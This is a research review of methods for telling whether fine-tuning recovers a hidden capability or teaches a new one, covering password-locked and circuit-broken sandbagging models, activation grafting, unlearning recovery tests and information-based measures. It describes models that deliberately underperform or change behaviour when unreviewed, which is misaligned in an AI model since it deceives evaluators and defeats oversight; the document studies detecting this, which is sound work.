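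If the lock had little effect on MMLU, the models would already have answered most of the demonstrations correctly, leaving training almost nothing to correct. Tuning the settings on MMLU would not have helped either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* provides a precedent. One correct demonstration of a locked task restored full performance in the 70-billion-parameter models, although it sometimes raised honest models' scores too. Demonstrations of tasks on which the models were not underperforming did not remove the lock.

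This is compatible with the strong transfer that Greenblatt and colleagues found between code and mathematics. Their model was locked on both tasks, so demonstrations of either one trained it away from answering badly.

The results for the selected heads also suggest that the demonstrations were uninformative. Switching the heads off in the password-locked base model gave a score of 57.6% without any demonstrations, and training them afterward on correct answers lowered it to 52.3%. On the instruct version, the training made almost no difference. The most likely explanation therefore seems to be some combination of too few demonstrations and the wrong benchmark. Fine-tuning the same models on a few hundred WMDP questions would test this.

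### Grafting from paired examples

Le and colleagues call their method reference-grafting. They give a locked model about 40 questions, each once with the password and once without, and record its activations at the last token of each prompt. At a given layer, the difference between the average activations in the two conditions defines a direction, v. When the model later answers a new question without the password, they change its activations h at that layer to

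h − (h · v)v + t\*v

Here v has length 1, h · v measures how far the activations extend along v, and t\* is the average of that measurement with the password present. The formula sets the component along v to t\* and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. The researchers apply it at up to five layers, which they choose by a search.

On the eleven password-locked models, which had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap and so did about as well as fine-tuning. Le and colleagues do not say how many demonstrations the fine-tuning runs used, so the comparison does not show which method needed fewer examples.

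The 40 pairs also differ from 40 demonstrations in that they require a way to make the model perform honestly, such as the password, rather than someone who knows the right answers. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, two pairs recovered 97% of the gap and five recovered all of it. But an evaluator who has the password doesn't need either method, and when Le and colleagues estimated the direction without a password, grafting recovered only about 28%. *Activation Flow* comes closer to the position of an evaluator without the password, because it calculates an edit to the activations from correct answers alone. With 40 answers, it reached an average of 85% on the six locked models, compared with 88% for fine-tuning.

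Le and colleagues also used grafting to move the component along v gradually from its locked value to its unlocked one. Accuracy stayed low at first, rose steeply about 61% of the way along, and then levelled off. Fine-tuning could plausibly unlock a model by shifting the same component, though these experiments didn't test this. If it does, fine-tuning could move the component halfway and leave the score almost unchanged, so a flat score over the first few demonstrations would be poor evidence that the capability was absent.

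In these tests, how a capability was hidden affected whether a direction transferred more than what the capability was. A direction fitted on one subject usually worked on others. For example, Le and colleagues fitted one on school science questions and used it to recover hidden answers about hazardous biology. But a direction from a model that underperformed because of its prompt recovered almost nothing from a model with a fine-tuned lock.

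### Intact capabilities that fine-tuning missed

The clearest false negative comes from circuit-broken models that Le and colleagues built. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. Grafting, which had recovered 99% on the ordinary lock, left the models slightly worse than before, at −11%. Yet the capability was intact. With the password, the models' accuracy was within four percentage points of the original ceiling, and removing the adapter that held the circuit-breaking restored the ordinary lock.

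Niyigaba and colleagues got much better results from fine-tuning the released circuit-broken base model, reaching 55% with LoRA. The two teams used different models, and circuit-breaking can vary in strength. Multiple-choice scores can also overstate how well a method works on these models. When Le and colleagues grafted a released circuit-broken model, it appeared to recover 89% of the gap when they scored only the answer letter. Its text was often incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% when they required coherent text.

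A companion study, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026), compared four ways of making a model underperform. A graft at a single layer worked in 28 of 33 runs on models locked by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but in none of the 15 runs on circuit-broken models. The researchers then stored what the attention heads compute from the password and supplied it to the model while it answered prompts without the password. This restored full accuracy in every circuit-broken model, so these models still had the capability even though the grafts had failed to restore it.

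Reinforcement learning can also produce a lock that is hard to open. Le and colleagues used it to train some models to underperform when writing free text. In three of four usable runs, no graft recovered the capability without making the model less fluent. The suppression seemed to be spread over the many tokens of the answer, so it could not be reversed at any single point.

Researchers can also build test models to resist recovery by training, as Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

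False negatives can also arise without any special resistance, because the training is too limited for the behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) gave each of five models a bad habit that appeared only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review its answers. They then fine-tuned the models on 450 examples that showed a habit openly, updating only 5% of the parameters. Four of the five models took up their own hidden habit almost as fully as they did when the researchers updated all the parameters.

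The fifth model's habit was laziness, which meant that when asked to do something to every item on a list, it completed only some of them. After the limited fine-tune, it struggled to show this habit, as did the four models that had never had it. Kane and colleagues suspect the list format was responsible, since the other habits all appear in ordinary prose. The lazy model differed most from a control without the habit when 10% to 50% of the parameters were updated, whereas 3% to 10% was enough for most of the other habits.

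## What the same fine-tuning does when the capability is absent

Locks that barely open lower the chance that a small fine-tune brings back a suppressed capability. Call that chance r_s, and call r_a the chance that the same fine-tune would teach the capability to a model that lacked it. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of suppression after a success = odds beforehand × (r_s / r_a)

In the invented example from the first section, even odds of suppression become 9 to 1 if r_s is 0.9 and r_a is 0.1, but only 1.5 to 1 if r_a is 0.6. The starting odds also matter, since a researcher who initially gave suppression a 10% chance would reach only 50%, even with r_a at 0.1.

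After a failure, the likelihood ratio is (1 − r_s) / (1 − r_a). If r_s is 0.9 and r_a is 0.1, a failed fine-tune lowers the probability of suppression from 50% to 10%. But if the lock is as hard to remove as circuit-breaking, r_s might be only 0.2, and the probability would fall only to about 47%.

The chance that fine-tuning succeeds, with or without the capability already present, depends on details such as the demonstrations, the number of passes over them and the score that counts as success. With enough data and training, a model can learn most things, so the chance approaches 1 in both cases and success is no longer evidence that the capability was already there.

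### Models that behave alike but learned different things

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of a suppressed capability with an absent one in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small, 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model of the same design on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities in both languages, until the two gave almost identical output. An auditor who could only prompt the models would have had little chance of telling which one had learned Korean.

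The researchers then fine-tuned both models on Korean text for 500 steps. The model that had previously learned Korean relearned it much faster than the English-only model at every learning rate they tried. A third model, which had started from random weights and learned only by imitating the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The pattern was the same with multiplication and division in place of Korean.

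The speed of relearning therefore provides information that a model's behaviour before fine-tuning does not. It's less clear where to draw the line between fast and slow. These models are tiny, and a whole language is a lot for a model to lack. The gap between the two learning curves could be much narrower for another capability, and an evaluator with a single model of unknown history would see only one of the curves.

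Lee and colleagues also found a way to produce the second curve without filtering any training data. They trained fresh networks to imitate models in which standard methods had suppressed Korean or multiplication. The fresh networks acquired only the abilities that the suppressed models still showed, and they learned the hidden ones substantially more slowly than the suppressed models did. Starting from a partly randomised copy of the suppressed model gave intermediate results, which fits the view that suppression and absence differ by degree.

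### Knowledge filtered out before pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied absent knowledge in larger models. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents about biology that people could misuse, roughly 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtering did not lower scores on unrelated subjects. On a multiple-choice test of the removed subject, the filtered models scored 34% to 35%, compared with 43% for an unfiltered model and 25% for guessing. So the filtered models still knew some of the subject, or could work out some of the answers.

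O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 24,000 documents about the missing subject, for some 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. By comparison, a few hundred worked solutions to mathematics problems might total a hundred thousand tokens. The researchers estimate that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose knowledge had been suppressed by other methods after pretraining. They still say that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. Each run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and they expect good training documents to be harder to obtain than computing time.

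Fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of ordinary encyclopedia articles, quickly restored the suppressed knowledge of circuit-broken models but did not change the filtered models' scores. Text that teaches almost nothing about a subject can evidently restore suppressed knowledge of it, but a model that never learned the subject has no such knowledge to restore.

A filtered model might also do badly because the filter had removed examples of the test format. To check, the researchers trained both kinds of model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing any that might teach the missing biology. The filtered model gained 1.96 percentage points and the unfiltered one 2.07. Practice with the format helped both about equally, so unfamiliarity with it could not explain the gap between them.

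The gap between suppressed and absent knowledge can be much smaller than this. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from the pretraining data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. For comparison, they suppressed medicine in an ordinary model with RMU, a method that disrupts a model's activations on a chosen topic. At the largest size, a model whose pretraining data had lost every token that a classifier labelled as medical needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the suppressed model. A model whose data had lost whole medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many.

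Part of the explanation is probably that removing documents leaves medical sentences in documents about other things. Rathi and Radford estimate that the document-filtered model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. For token removal, they estimate a factor of over 7,000. The ratio of 1.5 therefore compares suppressed knowledge with knowledge that was only partly absent. A chat model's pretraining data usually contains at least scattered traces of any view that people have published, so the chat model's gaps may be more like those of the document-filtered model.

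The suppressed model started out worse at predicting medical text than any of the filtered ones, but it improved steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually. An evaluator who recorded only the number of tokens needed for full recovery would miss most of this difference. Rathi and Radford also found that, as model size increased, suppressed models became easier to restore at a faster rate than filtered ones did, so the test may work better on large models.

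### Gains in models with nothing hidden

A model can quickly learn a capability that it completely lacked. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested whether image classifiers had really forgotten a category, and included networks that had never trained on the category and recognised none of its images. After one relearning procedure, these networks reached between 72% and 100% accuracy on the missing category in TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 categories, and between 47% and 95% in CIFAR-100, which has 100. But in CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, no network got above about 7%.

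One plausible reason is that a network that can distinguish 199 kinds of object already has most of the visual features it needs to recognise another. If so, r_a rises with how much a model has already learned about related things. That would complicate tests on large chat models, which have learned something about nearly every subject.

Language models that were never locked can also improve after fine-tuning on a single demonstration. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the auditors fine-tuned each model on one correct solution for many passes and kept the pass with the largest gain. An unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained ten percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks. Another model without a lock gained ten points on difficult science questions, and the auditors still suspected it of hiding its ability. On noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100%. The opponent always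 played the same way, so a model could succeed by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

The noughts and crosses result is a false alarm by any standard, because the demonstration contained the answer to the test. The ten-point gains are false alarms for an auditor looking for deliberate underperformance, but the models may still have had an ability that the usual prompt didn't bring out. The researchers say that some of the original models may have performed below their ability. A demonstration of a programming task raised the unmodified Llama model's reasoning score by ten points, as much as a demonstration of reasoning did. That gain looks more like a general improvement in how the model answers than something it learned about the task.

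Fine-tuning raised both locked models above their scores with the password, so removing the lock can't explain the whole gain. One of the models underperformed only on security challenges. The password raised its score on those by 13 points, while training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. An auditor who attributed the whole gain to hidden ability would have overestimated the lock's effect almost threefold.

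Scores can even rise when the training material is false. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on documents that another language model had rewritten to contain incorrect biology, hoping to make the missing knowledge harder to learn. These documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with biological vocabulary to exploit clues in the answer options. On the original version of the test, always choosing the longest option scored 46%, and three other language models got at least half the answers right without seeing the questions. The researchers dropped the questions that all three could guess, but some clues may have remained.

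Models can also learn some things they lack more easily than others. Filtering toxic text out of pretraining data has not protected models as well as filtering out biology text. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models filtered for toxicity, those models were not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones. The researchers speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. A propensity, such as being toxic or following certain principles, doesn't depend on precise knowledge, so a model may pick it up easily. A habit of taking one side on contested questions is arguably a propensity too, and a low r_a for facts would not apply to it.

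In these results, r_a ranges from close to 0 to close to 1, depending on the capability and the test. Therefore, no fixed number of demonstrations can distinguish fine-tuning that reveals a capability the model already had from fine-tuning that teaches it a new one.

### A test on facts the training cannot teach

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, raised this problem for machine unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Researchers had been judging unlearning by how many fine-tuning steps or examples it took to restore the knowledge. Deeb and Roger object that this count has no reliable baseline, so it can't establish whether the knowledge was hidden or gone. The count can also mislead when an unlearning method only slows fine-tuning.

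They solve this with a held-out recovery test. They randomly divide a set of facts that the model has supposedly unlearned into a part T, which the evaluator may use for training, and a part V, which is kept for testing. The facts have to be independent, so that nobody could work out one from the others. For example, knowing that *Pac-Man* came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone work out that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975. If training on T restores the model's knowledge of V, that knowledge must have come from the weights.

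Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the model's weights before unlearning, and U(θ) the weights afterward. Unlearning has removed the answer completely if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

In their example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so accuracy on V after training on T serves as an estimate. High accuracy means the information is still there, but low accuracy is weaker evidence that it was removed, because another method might still recover it.

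To compare results across datasets, Deeb and Roger use a ratio:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T)

Giving the original model the same training cancels out much of the benefit of practising the format. But the recovery rate does not subtract what a model would score by guessing. Suppose the original model scores 60% (an invented figure) on four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%. A recovery rate of 88% then means the locked model scores about 53% after fine-tuning, which is 79% of the way from guessing to the original score.

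They used four datasets, each with 628 questions in T and 157 in V, and ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B.

| Dataset | Facts | How the model learned them | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of 20th-century events | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| MMLU | Exam questions, split by subject | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| WMDP-Deduped | Hazardous knowledge, with overlapping questions removed | Pretraining | At least 88% |
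| Random Birthdays | Invented people and their birth years | Fine-tuning for the experiment | High after RMU, below 35% after the other two methods |

Besides RMU, they tried training on incorrect answers and gradient difference, which trains the model to make the unwanted text less probable and other text more probable. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on other knowledge fell by no more than 5%. They used plain-text statements for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so the knowledge had to come back in a different format. They also tried much stronger unlearning with RMU on the Years dataset. Even when it reduced accuracy on other knowledge to 25%, training on T brought back much of V.

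The birthdays provide the check on r_a. Because the names and years are random, T cannot contain any clue to V. Deeb and Roger trained the original Llama model on T without first teaching it the birthdays, and its best score on V was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. That score is the highest from several attempts on a small test, so chance could explain most of the difference. Training on T taught the model almost nothing about V, as the test requires.

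On this dataset, gradient difference and training on incorrect answers also seem to have removed most of the information. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 25%, so at a rate below 35%, little hidden knowledge could remain. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are stored superficially and are easy to erase. The result at least shows that the test doesn't always indicate hidden knowledge.

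This kind of test also depends on carefully prepared data. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and training on T appeared to recover the information after unlearning. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for the same two methods.

Deeb and Roger built a model much like a password-locked one to see whether the test could miss knowledge that was there. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, and then trained only the second half to hide some people's birthdays while continuing to give others'. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%. Training on T quickly raised it to 83%, about the same as for the birthdays the model had not learned to hide. They warn that the test might still fail if a model hid each fact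 in a different place.

### Choosing the training facts and the control

Later studies have applied the same idea. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses the split into T and V to score new unlearning methods. In image classifiers, *From Dormant to Deleted* reports that accuracy on forgotten images rose from around 50% to nearly 100% after fine-tuning only on other images. A control network retrained from scratch without the forgotten images stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning. The fine-tuning restored almost all the suppressed knowledge without improving the control network's accuracy, so the ratio of r_s to r_a was about as favourable as it can be.

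The choice of T can affect whether fine-tuning recovers what a model has unlearned. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) worked with a model that had learned facts about 200 fictitious authors and then unlearned ten of them. They tested whether retraining restored the model's ability to name those ten from their birthplaces and dates of birth. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, retraining on other questions about the same ten authors recovered none of the names, even though the questions and answers contained them. Retraining on naming questions about authors the model had never unlearned recovered the names after a few updates.

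Training on text that contained the missing names did not restore them, but training on text with only the right form of question did. The second text can't have taught the model the ten names, so this is good evidence that they were suppressed. It also means that a test with the wrong form of question in T could easily miss suppressed knowledge. Yoon and colleagues attributed an earlier finding that the topic of the retraining text matters most partly to unequal amounts of training. When they gave every text the same number of updates, the advantage of related text mostly disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge as descriptions of the characters did.

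Many capabilities don't divide into independent facts. In programming, which Deeb and Roger give as an example, practice on some problems helps with others. The same is true to some extent of algebra and geometry. Transfer between subjects in password-locked models would be stronger evidence that fine-tuning reveals latent capability if it were compared with the effect of the same algebra training on a model that had never learned geometry.

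When the training items do help with the test items, researchers can measure how much they help a control model and subtract it. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) does this for models of knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. A model retrained without the deleted facts still regains some of them when it trains further on the remaining graph. The study therefore defines

leakage = (rise in the unlearned model's score) − (rise in the retrained model's score)

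where both scores are for the deleted facts. Zero leakage means that the unlearned model relearns no faster than one that never had the facts. Retraining is affordable for a small model, but hardly anyone could pretrain a second copy of a large chat model without a particular set of opinions. For opinions, a held-out test on other topics is the more practical control, provided that the topics are independent enough.

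## Measuring elicitation and teaching in bits and parameters

A count of demonstrations ignores how much of each answer the model could already predict. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called excess description length (EDL), which is the information, in bits, that a model takes from its demonstrations and can use on new examples. The research team includes Roger, who proposed password-locked models.

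### The coding idea

Fine-tuning minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the demonstrated answer. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 1 bit if that probability is one half, 3 bits if it is one eighth, and 0 if it is 1. The loss is also roughly the length of the shortest message that would convey the answer to someone who has the same model, so an answer the model already predicts well needs only a short message.

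Donoway and colleagues explain the measure with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a set of questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. They have identical copies of a model and have agreed exactly how to train it. Alice wants Bob to end up with the same fine-tuned model, but the weights could take billions of bits to send, so she sends the answers instead. She encodes the first answer using the untrained model. Bob decodes it, and both train their copies on it, so the copies stay identical. She then encodes the second answer using the updated model, and so on. If the model is learning something general, the messages tend to get shorter.

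The total length of Alice's messages is the sum of the losses just before each update. Bob would have needed some of those bits even if he had had the finished model from the start, because it does not predict new answers perfectly either. EDL leaves that part out:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th demonstration before the model trains on it, n is the number of demonstrations, and L is the finished model's average loss on test examples. EDL adds up how far each ℓᵢ is above L. The sum uses only losses from the first pass over the data, since Bob has all the answers after that. Further passes can still raise EDL by lowering L.

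Suppose a model trains on five demonstrations, with losses of 3.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and its final test loss is 0.5 bits. The training losses add up to 5.1 bits. Subtracting five times the test loss, or 2.5 bits, gives an EDL of 2.6 bits, of which 2.5 come from the first demonstration. Now suppose another model's loss falls steadily from 3.0 to 0.5 bits over 1,000 demonstrations, and its final test loss is also 0.5 bits. Its average training loss is 1.75 bits, which is 1.25 above its final test loss, so its EDL is about 1,250 bits. Both models start and finish with the same loss, but the second has taken in about 480 times as much information.

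A low EDL is evidence of elicitation only if performance has risen a lot. Training that achieves nothing also gives a low EDL, because the losses never fall. Donoway and colleagues give the example of random answers, which a model can memorise but which don't help it predict the answers to new questions. The expected EDL is therefore zero however long the training lasts. Researchers can use this as a check on real data by shuffling the answers and measuring EDL again.

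### Rules, parts and formats

A model can improve a lot from a few bits if it only has to choose among things it can already do. Suppose a learner has eight rules for answering questions, considers them equally likely, and gets a question that each rule answers differently. The correct answer has a probability of one eighth, so seeing it provides 3 bits and rules out seven of the eight rules. From then on the learner answers every question correctly. The number of bits depends on how many rules there are, not on how complicated they are, so one rule could be "copy the question" and another could be all of school mathematics. For a password-locked model, the choice might be between two rules, answering well and answering badly.

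The answer must carry enough information to settle the choice. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit on average, which would typically leave about four of the eight rules. Donoway and colleagues suggest in places that one such answer can decide among many rules, but it can do so only if the learner thought that answer unlikely. Their formal result assumes that only one rule fits the example and that the rules are spread evenly over the possible answers. Both can be true only if there are as many possible answers as rules. A worked solution in mathematics can take an enormous number of forms, so one solution can identify a single rule from a very large set.

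Teaching looks different when a task has many separate parts. In another of the toy models, a task consists of K concepts, and each demonstration covers one of them at random. The model learns a concept the first time it sees it, and doing so lowers the loss on that concept by Δ bits. This is the coupon collector's problem from probability theory, in which someone who collects random coupons needs about K ln K of them to get a full set (K times the natural logarithm of K, with a somewhat higher exact figure). Donoway and colleagues derive the expected EDL after n demonstrations as approximately

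EDL ≈ KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

The total EDL grows with the square of n at first and eventually levels off at KΔ, so the EDL per demonstration rises, peaks at n ≈ 1.8K, and then falls. The table compares the choice among eight rules with an invented task of this kind that has 100 concepts worth 3 bits each.

| Demonstrations | Choosing one of eight rules: total bits | Bits per demonstration | Learning 100 concepts: total bits | Bits per demonstration |
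|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.03 | 80 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.003 | 300 | 0.30 |

After ten demonstrations, the model learning the concepts has the lower EDL because it has not learned much yet, so a single measurement at that point would be misleading. Donoway and colleagues track EDL per demonstration as the dataset grows. They expect it to fall from the start in elicitation and to rise for a while in teaching.

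Learning the answer format can hide this rise. If a task requires answers in the form "The answer is X", a model picks up the wording within a few demonstrations, whether or not it can work out X. This early gain carries over to new questions, so it counts toward EDL. EDL per demonstration then falls as the wording becomes familiar, and rises only when the model starts to learn how to find X. An experiment that ended before this rise would show quick improvement with diminishing returns, as elicitation does. Donoway and colleagues recommend calculating the loss only on the answer tokens, excluding the format wording, or teaching the format beforehand.

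*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) classes much format and style training as elicitation, on the grounds that the base model can already produce such output reliably. A model that quickly adopts a format could probably already produce it, but the quick adoption is not evidence that the model had the skill the format was meant to display.

EDL can also understate an important gain because it averages over the whole test distribution. If fine-tuning teaches a rule that saves 1 bit but applies to only 2% of test questions, the average test loss falls by 0.02 bits. A model could therefore become much better at a rare and dangerous kind of question while EDL hardly changed. An evaluator who cares about such questions has to test them separately.

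### Tests on language models

*Bits That Count*, a companion paper presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, applies EDL to language models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It reports that, to reach comparable performance, elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching, and that in many cases a few bits from a single example unlock a large share of what a model can do. Donoway and colleagues add that the two patterns of EDL, falling from the start or rising first, held across Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. When they shuffled the answers, EDL dropped to nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

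These comparisons would be circular if the researchers had classified tasks as elicitation by how fast the models learned them. A controlled test avoids this problem. The researchers first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operator notation, and then measured EDL on a target task that needed it. Teaching the skill first changed the pattern from that of teaching to that of elicitation and lowered the information thresholds by a factor of about 10 to 100. The target task was the same in both conditions, so its difficulty can't explain the change.

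This is the reverse of a password lock, since the researchers added a skill instead of hiding one. The test somewhat favours EDL, though, because a skill the model has just practised on closely related problems is probably easier to elicit than one it picked up in fragments during pretraining. The factor of 10 to 100 also comes from particular arithmetic tasks, so an evaluator can't use it as a cut-off for other tasks.

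The same experiments measured how much information a small adapter can take in before it does worse than training all the weights. Donoway and colleagues report a limit of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit per parameter for teaching. An adapter with three million parameters, about the smallest that ordinary LoRA allows on an eight-billion-parameter model, would reach its limit at 30,000 to 300,000 bits in elicitation and over three million in teaching. The lower limit for elicitation is odd, since the adapter has the same capacity either way. Perhaps it reflects how little there is to absorb rather than how much the adapter can hold. Donoway and colleagues do not settle the theoretical basis for the thresholds.

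### How much a small adapter can hold

The number of trained parameters limits what a fine-tune can teach, because new content has to be stored in them. To measure how much an adapter can store, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters to memorise sequences of random tokens in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* Random sequences have no patterns to learn, and pretraining could not have helped the model predict them, so each bit of improvement in its predictions must be a bit stored in the adapter.

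Their LoRA adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter on a very small model, compared with just under 4 when they trained all of that model's weights. The smallest LoRA adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2 to 2.5 bits per parameter. At 2 bits each, three million parameters would hold six million bits, or about 750 kilobytes, the size of a long book in plain text. Fine-tuning on a few hundred short answers would use only a small fraction of that capacity, so the size of such an adapter does not prevent teaching.

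Tan, Du and Feng also attached adapters to a frozen network with random weights. When training could adjust the overall scale of the network's output, these adapters stored about as much as adapters on a pretrained network. An adapter evidently doesn't need a pretrained network to store new material.

A small percentage of a model's parameters can still be a large number. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that an adapter with about 0.03% as many trained parameters as full fine-tuning recovered 73% to 90% of full fine-tuning's performance on reasoning tasks. The training data was roughly ten million tokens. In a model with ten billion parameters, 0.03% would be three million, which is plenty of room for new content. To show that an adapter is too small to have taught the model new content, researchers have to train far fewer parameters than this.

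### Recovering a capability with a handful of parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) measures elicitation by training only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share of the gap recovered follows an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained parameters increases. This pattern held across tasks, model sizes and model families.

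A parameter stored in 32 bits can't hold more than 32 bits of information, so 100 of them hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes. That is too little for the rules of arithmetic and a large vocabulary, for example. If changing 100 parameters produces half of the improvement, the model must already have contained nearly everything needed for that half. The 95% figure is weaker evidence, because ten thousand parameters could in principle hold 320,000 bits. At the rates Tan, Du and Feng measured, they would hold 20,000 or more, which is enough for a fair number of new facts.

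The "gap" here also runs from the model's score before fine-tuning to its score after full fine-tuning, unlike the gap researchers measure with password-locked models. Nobody knows how much of the score after fine-tuning comes from elicitation. Running the random-parameter experiment on locked models would show how many parameters it takes to elicit a skill the model certainly has.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further down with a method called TinyLoRA. It changes each weight matrix W to

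W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions in W, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which all the matrices in the model can share. Reinforcement learning on 13 such numbers (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. With 120 numbers, it reached 95%.

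Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the knowledge needed for these problems and only have to change its style. It may do better simply by writing longer solutions. Some of their other results fit this explanation. Larger models, which have presumably learned more in pretraining, needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best scores. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, and earlier researchers had suspected that Qwen models saw similar problems during pretraining.

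Part of the 15-point gain may come from simply learning a format. In a second experiment reported by Morris and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and training 13 parameters raises it only to 91.8%. The second starting score comes from another research group, and a difference in how the questions were put to the model could explain why the two starting scores differ. If so, much of the first gain would come from learning the format. Harder problems left more room for improvement. Across six mathematics tests, the same model averaged 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 parameters and 55.2% after full fine-tuning, so the 13 parameters closed about two thirds of the gap.

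### Why the training method changes the count

The figure of 13 parameters applies to reinforcement learning. When Morris and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same problems, the model reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning.

Their explanation is that a reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit for each answer the model tries, and that bit only indicates whether the answer was right. A written demonstration contains many more bits, most of them about wording, layout and other choices that don't affect correctness. SFT trains the model to reproduce all of it, so these details use up a tiny adapter's capacity. Tan, Du and Feng's measurements support this. On three-digit addition, with accuracy held equal, SFT stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples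 as reinforcement learning did. When they planted random two-digit secrets in the training answers, SFT stored 92% of the information in them. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a secret and so never earned a reward for it.

If SFT with very few parameters fails to elicit a skill, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill, because the demonstrations may have contained too much other information for so few parameters to encode.

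Even when the number of parameters and the type of reward are fixed, the result depends on how well the training method searches. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, used the TinyLoRA adapter on ten models but replaced the usual gradient-based training with Bayesian optimisation. This method tries values for the parameters, scores the model on a batch of problems with each set, and uses a statistical model of the scores to choose what to try next. With two parameters, it beat reinforcement learning by 4.9 percentage points on GSM8K for the Qwen2.5-7B base model. For Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models of similar size, the difference was 0.2 points or less. Because a better method might need fewer parameters, counts like these are upper bounds, as *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* acknowledges about its own.

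### Where few bits can mislead

EDL also depends on the training method. Donoway and colleagues consider this appropriate because some methods extract information more efficiently than others, but the dependence can be large when there are few demonstrations. In the earlier example, five demonstrations gave 2.6 bits. With a lower learning rate, the losses might have been 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. If further passes still brought the test loss down to 0.5, EDL would be 7.5 bits. If the model had instead trained on all five in a single batch, the loss on each would have been about 3.0 bits, because the model updates only after a whole batch, and EDL would be 12.5 bits. The data and the final test loss are the same in all three cases. Comparisons between models or tasks therefore make sense only if the learning rate, batch size and other settings stay fixed.

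Estimates from small fine-tunes are also noisy. The relative uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so it is greatest in experiments reported to elicit a skill with one or two examples. Averaging over several random selections of demonstrations would help. A model trained hundreds of times on one example may also become overconfident, and its test loss can then rise even as its accuracy improves. In that case, EDL might be close to zero or negative after a successful fine-tune.

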